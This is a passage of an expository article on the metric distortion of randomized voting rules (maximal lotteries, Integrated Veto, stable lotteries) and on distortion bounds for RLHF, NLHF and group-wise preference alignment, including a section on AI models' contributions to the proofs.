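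A suitable rule from the other family does well on each example. In the first, $x$ beats every other candidate by $n-1$ votes to 1, so a rule that elects Condorcet winners picks it. In the second, half the voters rank $x$ first, so Random Dictatorship elects it half the time and loses only a factor of 2.

The best of the pairwise rules is the maximal lottery, which Germain Kreweras proposed in the 1960s. It comes from a game. Two players each name a candidate, a randomly drawn voter picks between the two, and the player who named the voter's choice wins. Players may randomize, and a maximal lottery is an equilibrium strategy: no candidate beats it with probability above 1/2. If there is a Condorcet winner, the lottery elects it for certain. In a cycle of three candidates with equal majorities, each candidate gets 1/3. (Nash learning from human feedback, a method of training AI models on comparisons,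 computes the same lottery when nothing limits how far the model may move.)

Charikar and colleagues proved that maximal lotteries have distortion 3, the best possible for rules that use only pairwise data. Deterministic rules of this kind cannot match it once there are enough candidates. They also showed that if a maximal lottery loses nearly a factor of 3, almost half the voters must be clustered tightly around the best candidate, as in the clone example. If clearly more than half of all voters prefer another candidate to the best one, they must include someone in the cluster, so that candidate is also close to the best one.

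A second rule, RaDiUS, exploits this. It fixes a threshold $\beta$ above one half and removes every candidate $b$ that is covered by some $a$, meaning that at least a share $\beta$ of voters prefer $a$ to $b$, and every candidate that beats $a$ by that share also beats $b$ by it. It then elects a random voter's favourite among the remaining candidates. RaDiUS alone does not get below 3 either. But running a maximal lottery about 55 percent of the time, and otherwise RaDiUS with a threshold drawn at random between 50 and 87.6 percent, gives a distortion bound of 2.753. This result, from 2023, was the first proof that lotteries can beat every deterministic rule by a constant, and the bound remained the best known for about three years.

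### How an equal mixture reaches 5/2

*An improved bound for the randomized metric distortion problem* (Frank, August 2026) replaced RaDiUS with a lottery based on vetoes and lowered the bound to 5/2. *Half Veto, Half Maximal Lottery, Five-halves Distortion* (Ye, 2026) independently arrived at the same rule and bound. The proof is short enough to give almost in full.

It rests on a test from the 2023 paper that mentions no distances at all. Take any set $I$ of candidates, neither empty nor complete, and a lottery that elects $j$ with probability $p(j)$. Write $s_{I\succ j}$ for the share of voters who rank every member of $I$ above $j$, and let

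$$\ell_I = \sum_{j\notin I} p(j)\, s_{I\succ j}, \qquad q(I) = \min_{i\in I}\ \Pr_v\big[v \text{ ranks some } j\notin I \text{ above } i\big].$$

$\ell_I$ is the chance that a random voter ranks all of $I$ above the winner. The number $q(I)$ is small when nearly all voters place some member of $I$ above every candidate outside it. If $\ell_I \le \lambda\, q(I)$ for every set $I$, the lottery's distortion is at most $1+2\lambda$.

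To see why, let $i^*$ be the best candidate, and let $I_t$ be the set of candidates within distance $t$ of it.

- Suppose electing $j$ instead of $i^*$ costs a voter more than $t$ extra. That voter must rank all of $I_t$ above $j$. Otherwise $j$ would be at least as close to the voter as some member of $I_t$, which is at most $t$ farther away than $i^*$. Adding up over all $t$, the lottery's expected extra cost per voter is at most $\int \ell_{I_t}\,dt$.
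- Suppose a voter ranks some $k$ outside $I_t$ above $i^*$. The voter is at least as close to $k$ as to $i^*$, and these two candidates are more than $t$ apart, so the voter is more than $t/2$ from $i^*$. Twice the average cost of $i^*$ is therefore at least $\int q(I_t)\,dt$.

If $\ell_I \le \lambda q(I)$ throughout, the extra cost is at most $2\lambda$ times the cost of $i^*$.

Frank's new lottery, **Integrated Veto**, uses the simultaneous version of Plurality Veto, in which all voters gradually lower the score of their least favourite remaining candidate at the same time. It elects each candidate with probability proportional to that candidate's average score over the whole process, rather than electing the last one remaining.

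This gives $\ell_I \le q(I)^2$. Let $R$ be the total score outside $I$ at some moment, and $B$ the share of voters who are then draining candidates outside $I$, so that $R$ falls at rate $B$. While $j$ is still standing, anyone who ranks all of $I$ above $j$ must be draining a candidate outside $I$, so $s_{I\succ j}\le B$. The total score falls steadily from 1 to 0 in one unit of time, which makes $j$'s probability twice its average score. Hence

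$$\ell_I \le 2\int_0^1 B\,R\,dt = R(0)^2 .$$

The initial score $R(0)$ is the share of voters whose favourite is outside $I$. Each of these voters ranks an outsider above every member of $I$, so $R(0)\le q(I)$.

For the maximal lottery, $\ell_I \le \min(q(I), 1/2)$. The bound of 1/2 holds because a voter who ranks all of $I$ above the winner prefers each member of $I$ to the winner, and no candidate beats a maximal lottery with probability above 1/2. Charikar and colleagues had already proved the bound of $q(I)$ with a longer argument.

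Each entry in the table is the $\lambda$ that these bounds require at a given value of $q$.

| | $q=0.25$ | $q=0.5$ | $q=0.75$ | $q=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Veto | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Maximal lottery | 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.5 |
| Equal mixture | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.75 |

Either rule alone needs $\lambda = 1$ for some $q$, which gives a distortion of 3. The equal mixture needs at most $\lambda = \frac34$, since $\frac12 q^2 + \frac12\min(q,\frac12) \le \frac34 q$ for all $q$ between 0 and 1. So its distortion is at most $1 + 2\cdot\frac34 = \frac52$.

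On the three-voter profile from the earlier sections, the maximal lottery elects the Condorcet winner $b$. Integrated Veto gives $a$, $c$ and $d$ a probability of 1/3 each, because each has one supporter and one opponent and they all run out of points at the same time. The mixture elects $b$ half the time and each of the others one time in six. In the earlier example where Plurality Veto elected a candidate with cost 6 when the minimum was 2, the mixture has an expected cost of 3, which is 1.5 times the minimum.

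Frank suggested that letting the weights of the two halves depend on the ballots might lower the bound further, but Ye ruled this out. In one family of elections, the same ballots fit two sets of distances. With one set, the maximal lottery loses a factor of nearly 3 and the veto lottery about 2. With the other set, these losses are reversed. If the veto lottery has weight $w$, the losses approach $3-w$ and $2+w$, and one of these is always at least 2.5. Weighting the moments of the veto process differently does not help either.

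### Stable lotteries

The next improvement changed the game that defines the maximal lottery instead of mixing rules. A defender now draws $k$ candidates from a lottery, and an attacker names one. A random voter then picks a favourite among all $k+1$, and the attacker wins if the voter picks the attacker's candidate. The defender's best lottery, called a stable $k$-lottery, holds every attacker to a winning probability of at most $1/(k+1)$. The voting rule elects a single candidate drawn from this lottery. With $k=1$ this is a maximal lottery, and as $k$ grows it approaches Random Dictatorship, so varying $k$ moves between the two kinds of rule that earlier work had to combine. The committee version of the stable lottery gave distortion of the optimal order, $\sqrt m$, for unit-sum utilities.

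*Stable Voting Rules on the Edge of Optimal Metric Distortion* (Cai, Frank and colleagues, 2026) proved that stable 2-lotteries and stable 3-lotteries both have distortion exactly $7/3$ (about 2.333). The worst case for $k=2$ resembles the clone example. The lottery is uniform over many candidates but leaves out the best one, $x$. A quarter of the voters are at $x$, at distance 2 from every other candidate. Each of the remaining voters ranks $x$ above a third of the lottery's candidates, and is at distance 3 from that third and distance 1 from $x$ and the other candidates. A random voter then ranks $x$ above both draws with probability $\frac14 + \frac34\cdot\frac19 = \frac13$, exactly the limit, so the lottery is stable. The average distance is 0.75 to $x$ and 1.75 to the lottery's winner.

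Under a maximal lottery, half the voters could be located at $x$. A larger $k$ reduces the number who can rank $x$ first, but it protects $x$ less when voters rank it somewhat lower, because $x$ then rarely beats all $k$ draws. The distortion therefore rises again beyond $k=3$.

Finding a stable 2-lottery also requires knowing only how often each candidate is the favourite within each group of three. Cai and colleagues show that no rule based on votes within triples can guarantee distortion below $7/3$. The election just described can be arranged so that voters rank any three candidates in all six orders equally often, so $x$ cannot be identified from votes within triples. The corresponding limits are 3 for pairs and $11/5$ for groups of four, and both can be achieved. Going from two options per survey question to three therefore improves the guarantee more than going from three to four.

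Their proof uses a separate inequality for each voter. A voter located at the best candidate has no cost there and a positive cost at most other candidates, so no finite ratio holds for that voter alone. If one draws $k+1$ candidates from a stable lottery and a random voter picks a favourite among them, that favourite has the same distribution as a single draw. For an individual voter, however, the best of $k+1$ draws is usually better than one draw, and the difference is largest for the voters whose inequalities would otherwise fail. The proof adds a correction based on this difference to each voter's inequality. The corrections make every inequality true and cancel out when summed over all voters.

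### Down to 2.1248

Shah (2026), in *Improving Randomized Metric Distortion to 2.1441*, made the number of draws random. His best version uses 1, 2, 9 or 10 draws, with probabilities of about 46, 19, 16 and 19 percent, and achieves a distortion of 2.1441. The defender must choose a single lottery before learning the number of draws, so computing a stable lottery for each number and mixing them does not produce this rule.

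Cai and colleagues generalized the game further. Let $r$ be the probability that a voter prefers the attacker's candidate to a single draw from the lottery. In the game with $k$ draws, the attacker wins with probability $r^k$. They allowed any continuous, nondecreasing function $g(r)$ in place of $r^k$ and searched for the best one. The best function rises steeply near $r=1$, because the voters who rank the best candidate above the whole lottery contribute the most to the distortion. The first version of the paper, in September 2026, gave a distortion bound of 2.1371, and a revision lowered it to 2.1248.

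| Date | Rule | Distortion at most | No rule of this kind can guarantee less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Random Dictatorship | 3 | 3 |
| 2023 | Maximal lottery and RaDiUS | 2.753 | |
| August 2026 | Maximal lottery and Integrated Veto | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| August 2026 | Stable lottery, random number of draws | 2.1441 | 2.136 |
| September 2026, since revised | Stable lottery, general $g$ | 2.1248 | 2.1232 |
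| 2016 | Any lottery | | 2 |
| 2021 | Any lottery | | 2.1126 |

The limits of 2.136 and 2.1232 apply to rules that fix the distribution of draws, or the function $g$, independently of the ballots. A proof in the proof-checking language Lean, accompanying the paper by Cai and colleagues, places the optimum for general $g$ between 2.12465 and 2.12466. This is about 0.012 above the universal lower bound of 2.1126, so if that bound is the true optimum, reaching it will take a different kind of rule. Cai and colleagues doubt that a natural rule would match the bound exactly, because the election used to prove it is so contrived.

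When choosing a voting rule, a gap of 0.012 hardly matters compared with whether people would accept a lottery at all. Charikar and colleagues concede that bad luck could be calamitous in an important decision, but point out that probabilities can also serve as shares, for example of a budget or of time in office. A town that divides its money between projects in these proportions gets the lottery's expected social cost without the gamble, provided that social costs scale with the shares.

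When the winner has to be drawn by lottery, it helps if the draw is simple. In *Distortion of Metric Voting with Bounded Randomness*, Cai, Gao and colleagues (2026) showed that a rule can keep distortion below 3 by a constant while drawing uniformly from a short list of candidates, which may include repeats. The length of the list does not depend on the size of the election. In *Robust Lottery Compression for Metric Voting*, Jia and Peng (2026) study how much of an unrestricted lottery's guarantee such short lists can preserve.

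### What AI models contributed

AI models did much of the mathematical work behind the 2026 results. Frank reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol suggested the equal mixture and its connection to maximal lotteries after a long discussion of another approach. The idea was close to existing work, since Charikar and colleagues had asked in 2023 whether variants of Plurality Veto could improve their bound.

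Shah says that GPT-5.6 Sol derived all the proofs in his paper. He supplied research directions, proof strategies and links to the literature, then checked the results and simplified the arguments.

Cai and colleagues came up with the idea of studying the distortion of stable $k$-lotteries. GPT-5.6 Sol proved the bound of $7/3$, including the voter-by-voter argument and the corrections that cancel. When asked to generalize, it lowered the bound to 2.236 and then, after more prodding, to 2.137. The later model GPT-6 Astra found the nearly exact optimum for general $g$ and produced the Lean proof. Its argument involved so much casework that the researchers used AI models again to find a simpler proof that people could follow. The published bound of 2.1248 comes from this simpler proof and is about 0.0001 higher than Astra's.

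## Distortion of AI training on human preferences

Companies that train language models on human feedback show many people two responses to the same prompt and record which one each person prefers. Like ranked ballots, these comparisons don't record how strongly anyone prefers one response to the other. The same model then serves everyone, so the training method has to combine conflicting preferences without this information.

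The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It first fits a single reward function, which scores every response, to everyone's choices. Then it trains the model to give high-scoring responses. The model is called a policy, which is a lottery over responses. The trained policy $\pi$ may move only a limited distance from the reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, the model before this training. The usual measure of distance is the KL divergence, $\sum_x \pi(x)\log\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)}$, which is large if $\pi$ often gives responses that $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ almost never gives.

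Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) searches for a maximal lottery among the policies within the permitted distance, meaning a policy that none of the others beats on average. It does this without fitting scores.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, asked how much average utility these methods lose when users want different things. Each user has a utility between 0 and 1 for each response and chooses according to the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of preferring $x$ to $y$ is

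$$\sigma\big(\beta\,(u(x)-u(y))\big), \qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

A larger $\beta$ means that choices follow utilities more reliably. At $\beta=5$, a user picks a response that is better by 0.2 about 73 percent of the time, and one that is better by 1 about 99.3 percent of the time. Writing $U(\pi)$ for the average utility of a policy, the distortion of a training method is

$$\mathrm{dist} = \sup\ \frac{\max_{\pi\ \text{permitted}} U(\pi)}{U(\pi_{\text{trained}})},$$

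with unlimited comparisons. The worst case is over all populations of users, reference policies and limits on movement. The best policy has to respect the same limit as the trained one, so a method is not penalized for utility that the limit puts out of reach.

### What win rates show about average utility

Noise in people's choices makes the problem easier. If someone could answer the same question many times, the share of answers favouring $x$ over $y$ would show how much better they think $x$ is. With one answer from each of many people, we see only the population's average win rate $p(x\succ y)$. This is an imperfect guide to average utility because the logistic curve $\sigma$ flattens out, so a preference five times as strong moves the win rate by less than five times as much.

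Gölz and colleagues put limits on this effect with two straight lines. Let $L=\frac14$ be the slope of $\sigma$ at zero and $\ell=(\sigma(\beta)-\frac12)/\beta$ its average slope between 0 and $\beta$. Then

$$\beta\big(\ell\,U(x)-L\,U(y)\big)\ \le\ p(x\succ y)-\tfrac12\ \le\ \beta\big(L\,U(x)-\ell\,U(y)\big).$$

The upper bound holds for each user. If the user likes $x$ at least as much as $y$, the curve lies below its tangent at zero, so the probability of choosing $x$ exceeds 1/2 by at most $\beta L(u(x)-u(y))$. Replacing $L$ with the smaller $\ell$ in the $u(y)$ term can only raise this bound. If the user prefers $y$, the curve lies below the chord with slope $\ell$, and replacing $\ell$ with $L$ in the $u(x)$ term can only raise the bound. Averaging over users gives the upper bound, and exchanging $x$ and $y$ gives the lower one.

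The guarantee for NLHF follows almost at once. Let $\pi^*$ be the best permitted policy. NLHF's policy does not lose to it on average, so its win rate against $\pi^*$ is at least 1/2, and the upper bound gives

$$0\le \beta\big(L\,U(\pi_{\mathrm{NLHF}})-\ell\,U(\pi^*)\big), \qquad \frac{U(\pi^*)}{U(\pi_{\mathrm{NLHF}})}\le\frac{L}{\ell}=\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}.$$

The bound is about 2.53 at $\beta=5$. If users choose the worst possible response over the best possible one 1 percent of the time, $\beta$ is about 4.6 and the bound is 2.34. The bound holds for any number of responses and any reference policy, regardless of how often each pair is compared.

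With one comparison per user and many possible responses, no method can guarantee lower distortion. Take $\beta=5$ and suppose that 2.5 percent of users value response $a$ at 1 and everything else at 0, while the other 97.5 percent value $a$ at 0 and everything else at 0.01. These shares are chosen so that $a$ wins half its comparisons against every other response, and all other pairs are tied too. The average utility of $a$ is about 0.025, and that of any other response is just under 0.01, a ratio of 2.53. But every recorded choice is equally likely to go either way, whichever response is $a$, so even unlimited data cannot identify $a$.

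With several comparisons per user, a method could look for people who keep favouring the same response. RLHF and NLHF don't do this, and the lower bound still applies to them. The data may also include too few comparisons per user to do much of this. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) cites Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare the responses of two anonymous models. The site's January 2024 dataset had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each.

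The bound grows with $\beta$, so the worst case gets worse as people choose more reliably. As $\beta$ goes to infinity, people always choose the response they prefer, so their choices no longer reflect how strongly they prefer it, and the bound becomes infinite. As $\beta$ goes to 0, the bound approaches 1, but the win rates become nearly equal and it takes a huge number of comparisons to tell them apart.

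### RLHF as the Borda rule

RLHF's scores rank responses by Borda score, which for pairwise data is the share of comparisons won. Fitting the scores by maximum likelihood makes each response's predicted number of wins equal its actual number. If all responses face the same mix of opponents, a higher score means a higher predicted share of wins, and so a higher actual share. Without a limit on how far the policy can move, RLHF puts all the probability on the response with the highest score, which is the Borda winner. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular variant that trains the policy without a separate reward function, gives the same result in this model.

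The Borda rule has infinite distortion when voters rank truthfully, but finite distortion with Bradley–Terry noise. Gölz and colleagues proved an upper bound of $(L/\ell)^2$, which is about $\beta^2/4$ for large $\beta$, and a lower bound that approaches $\beta$. Alipour and Goyal then reduced the upper bound to $\beta\,\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$, twice the bound for NLHF. At $\beta=5$, RLHF without a limit on movement therefore has a distortion between about 3.48 and 5.07.

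Chatbot Arena ranks models by fitting the same kind of scores, so its top model could give users only about $1/\beta$ of the average utility of another model on the list. The loss could be larger if the site compares some pairs much more often than others, and it does show new and highly ranked models more often.

Noise also changes how other rules compare. Alipour and Goyal show that Copeland has the same upper bound as Borda, while Plurality can lose a factor on the order of $e^\beta$ or $m$, whichever is smaller. Random Dictatorship, which never loses more than a factor of 3 in the metric model, can lose a factor of nearly $m$ here. Suppose everyone values one response at 0.99, but each small group has its own favourite, worth 1 to that group and 0 to everyone else. If $\beta$ is large enough, Random Dictatorship almost always picks one of these favourites. Plurality Veto, which is optimal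 among deterministic rules in the metric model, can lose a factor of at least $(\beta\ln m)/6$ over a wide range of $\beta$.

### When the policy can move only a little

The limit on movement can make RLHF much worse than the Borda rule. Gölz and colleagues show this in an example with three responses. The following numbers are for a version of it with $\beta=5$.

| Response | Utility to 97% of users | Utility to 3% of users | Average utility | Win rate against $c$ |
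|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 0.2 | 0 | 0.194 | 3.2% |
| $b$ | 0 | 1 | 0.030 | 3.6% |
| $c$ | 1 | 0 | 0.970 | |

Suppose that $c$ appears in the comparison data about 150 times as often as $a$ or $b$. Nearly all the evidence about $a$ and $b$ then comes from comparisons with $c$, where $b$ does slightly better, so RLHF gives $b$ a higher score than $a$. In direct comparisons $a$ beats $b$ 71 percent of the time, but these are too rare to affect the order. The few people who like $b$ have a large effect on the scores because the majority's choices fall where the curve relating utility to choice probability is nearly flat. The majority gets 0.2 more utility from $a$ than from $b$, but is only 1.1 percentage points more likely to choose $a$ over $c$ than to choose $b$ over $c$.

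This matters only if the policy cannot move to $c$, which has the highest score. Suppose the reference policy splits nearly all its probability evenly between $a$ and $b$ and gives $c$ almost none. With a KL limit of $\log 2$, the trained policy can move almost entirely to $a$ or to $b$, but $c$ must stay rare. RLHF chooses $b$ and loses a factor of about 6.5, while NLHF chooses $a$.

The loss grows exponentially with $\beta$. At $\beta=10$, suppose $a$ is worth 0.1 to the majority and $c$ is about 22,000 times as common in the data as $a$ or $b$. A minority of 0.02 percent is then enough to put $b$ ahead, and RLHF loses a factor of about 500 in welfare. If the two responses in a comparison are not drawn independently, RLHF's distortion has no upper bound, even for a fixed $\beta$.

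In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (2026), Oko, Ulichney and colleagues showed that the exponential loss comes from a mismatch between the comparison data and the reference policy. They analysed RLHF with reward clipping, which caps the fitted scores before training the policy. If the compared responses come from the reference policy, the distortion is of order $\beta$, the same as for NLHF. Otherwise, in what they call a representative regime, it is of order $\beta B$ up to logarithmic factors, where $B$ bounds the logarithm of the ratio between a response's probability in the comparison data and its probability under the reference policy. $B$ is 2.3 if no response is more than ten times as common in one as in the other, and 4.6 if the limit is a hundred times. In the three-response example, $c$ accounts for almost 99 percent of the responses in the data and almost none of the reference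 policy's output.

This greatly weakens the case against RLHF based on the exponential bound. Developers can avoid the mismatch by collecting comparisons of responses from the model they are about to train. Reusing comparisons of responses from a very different model is riskier. NLHF still has the stronger guarantee because it holds for any comparison data and has an exact constant, whereas the results for RLHF give only the order of magnitude.

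### Different responses for different groups

All these bounds concern a single policy for everyone, but a chatbot often has some information about its user. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) examines whether the NLHF bound can hold within each of many groups at once. This is easy if the groups do not overlap, because a developer can run NLHF separately for each. But someone who is both a coffee expert and a parent belongs to two groups and can get only one policy. Treating every combination of $K$ groups separately could require $2^K$ policies, with very little data for most of them.

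Their algorithm, GLHF, instead maintains one lottery and one weight for each group. Each user gets a weighted mixture of the lotteries for their groups, and their single comparison then updates those groups' lotteries and weights. With enough data, no permitted lottery beats the resulting policy on average within any group. By the same inequality, the NLHF bound then holds for each group, relative to the best single lottery for that group. The amount of data needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, but a group with 1 percent of users needs about ten times as many total comparisons as one with 10 percent.

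Brodkey and colleagues tested this on ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people. They used six overlapping groups: everyone, and groups based on age, coffee expertise, gender, having children and working from home. They turned the ratings into one simulated comparison per person and used held-out ratings to measure utility. The reference policy served each coffee with equal probability, and the KL limit of 0.5 capped any coffee's probability at about 73 percent. In a second study, the language model Claude Haiku 4.5 rated six answers to "Why is the sky blue?" while playing sixteen different personas.

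| Average distortion for the worst-off group | Coffee | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| GLHF | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| GLHF without group information | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| NLHF | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Untrained uniform lottery | 1.12 | 1.74 |

In the coffee ratings, the worst-off group would have done better with a random coffee than with either policy trained for the whole population. Those policies raised average utility overall but lowered it for several groups. Random choice did much worse in the second study, partly because two of the six answers were factually wrong.

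Except for ties, these comparisons always followed the ratings. This corresponds to $\beta=\infty$, where the theory gives no guarantee. With noise at $\beta=4$, the coffee figures were similar, at 1.09 for GLHF and 1.27 for NLHF. The researchers chose the coffee groups by judgment after looking at part of the data, so the size of the improvement may not carry over to other groups.

### Bounds based on features

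When choices contain no noise, a different assumption about utilities can keep distortion finite. *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice* (Ge, Kehne and Vorobeychik, 2026) describes each response by $d$ non-negative features that add up to 1. Each user has weights that also add up to 1, and a response's utility is the weighted sum of its features. The paper's bounds depend on $d$ and not on the enormous number of possible responses, so adding near-copies of a response does not make the guarantee worse.

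The best lottery has a distortion of order $\sqrt d$ when the features are known, and order $d$ is achievable from the rankings alone. For rules that pick a single winner, the best possible distortion is between the orders of $d^2$ and $d^3$. The rule that achieves $d^3$ finds, for each feature, the response that has the most of it, and holds a Plurality vote among these at most $d$ candidates. Every user values their favorite candidate at $1/d^2$ or more, and the winner gets at least $1/d$ of the votes, so its average utility is at least $1/d^3$.

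These bounds are more useful when fewer features are needed to describe people's tastes. With 2,500 features, $\sqrt d$ is 50. The model also doesn't allow negative weights, so representing a user who dislikes jargon requires adding a feature for plain language.

### How much the assumptions matter

The Bradley–Terry results assume that everyone has the same $\beta$, which makes users who answer carelessly look like users with weak preferences. A user with $\beta=1$ who thinks one response is better by 1 chooses it 73 percent of the time, as often as a user with $\beta=5$ who thinks it is better by 0.2. If one group of users answers more carelessly than the rest, its preferences will count for less. The proof for NLHF can be adapted to this case by using the steepest slope and the shallowest chord among all users. If $\beta$ varies between 1 and 5, the bound is about 5.4, compared with 2.53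 when every user has $\beta=5$.

Distortion also depends on what counts as zero utility. Alipour and Goyal point out that users in this model respond to differences in utility, while distortion is a ratio of utilities. Adding 0.5 to every utility in the coin-flip example changes nobody's choices but lowers the ratio from 2.53 to 1.03. The ratio is meaningful if zero stands for a useless response, but comparisons alone are not enough to locate that point.

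One of Brodkey and colleagues' results avoids this problem by bounding the difference in average utility. Applied to the whole population, it implies that NLHF's policy falls short of the best permitted policy by at most $L/\ell-1$ times a measure of disagreement. This measure is the average utility if everyone got their own favourite response, minus the average utility of the best permitted policy. In the coin-flip example at $\beta=5$, the bound is about 0.015, which is also the actual loss from choosing a response other than $a$. If everyone has the same favourite and the policy can move to it, the bound is zero.

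Gölz and colleagues also treat each prompt separately, assuming that the policy can choose the best lottery for each one and that there are enough comparisons to estimate its win rates. A bound that holds for every prompt also holds on average across prompts. But real training data cover only a tiny fraction of possible prompts, and these bounds do not include the errors a model makes when it generalizes from those prompts to others.

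Finally, the analysis takes average utility as the goal. In the coin-flip example, the response with the highest average utility is worthless to 97.5 percent of users. A utilitarian would still choose it, because each of those users loses only 0.01 while each of the others gains 1. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) defends adding up utilities this way with widely accepted axioms, but notes that its own utilities describe outcomes that are certain, whereas the theorem behind the argument concerns gambles.

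Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, show how to maximize total welfare while limiting the harm to any person or group, assuming that utilities are linear in known features. To enforce such limits, a developer must estimate what each person or group wants, which is impossible with only one anonymous comparison per user.
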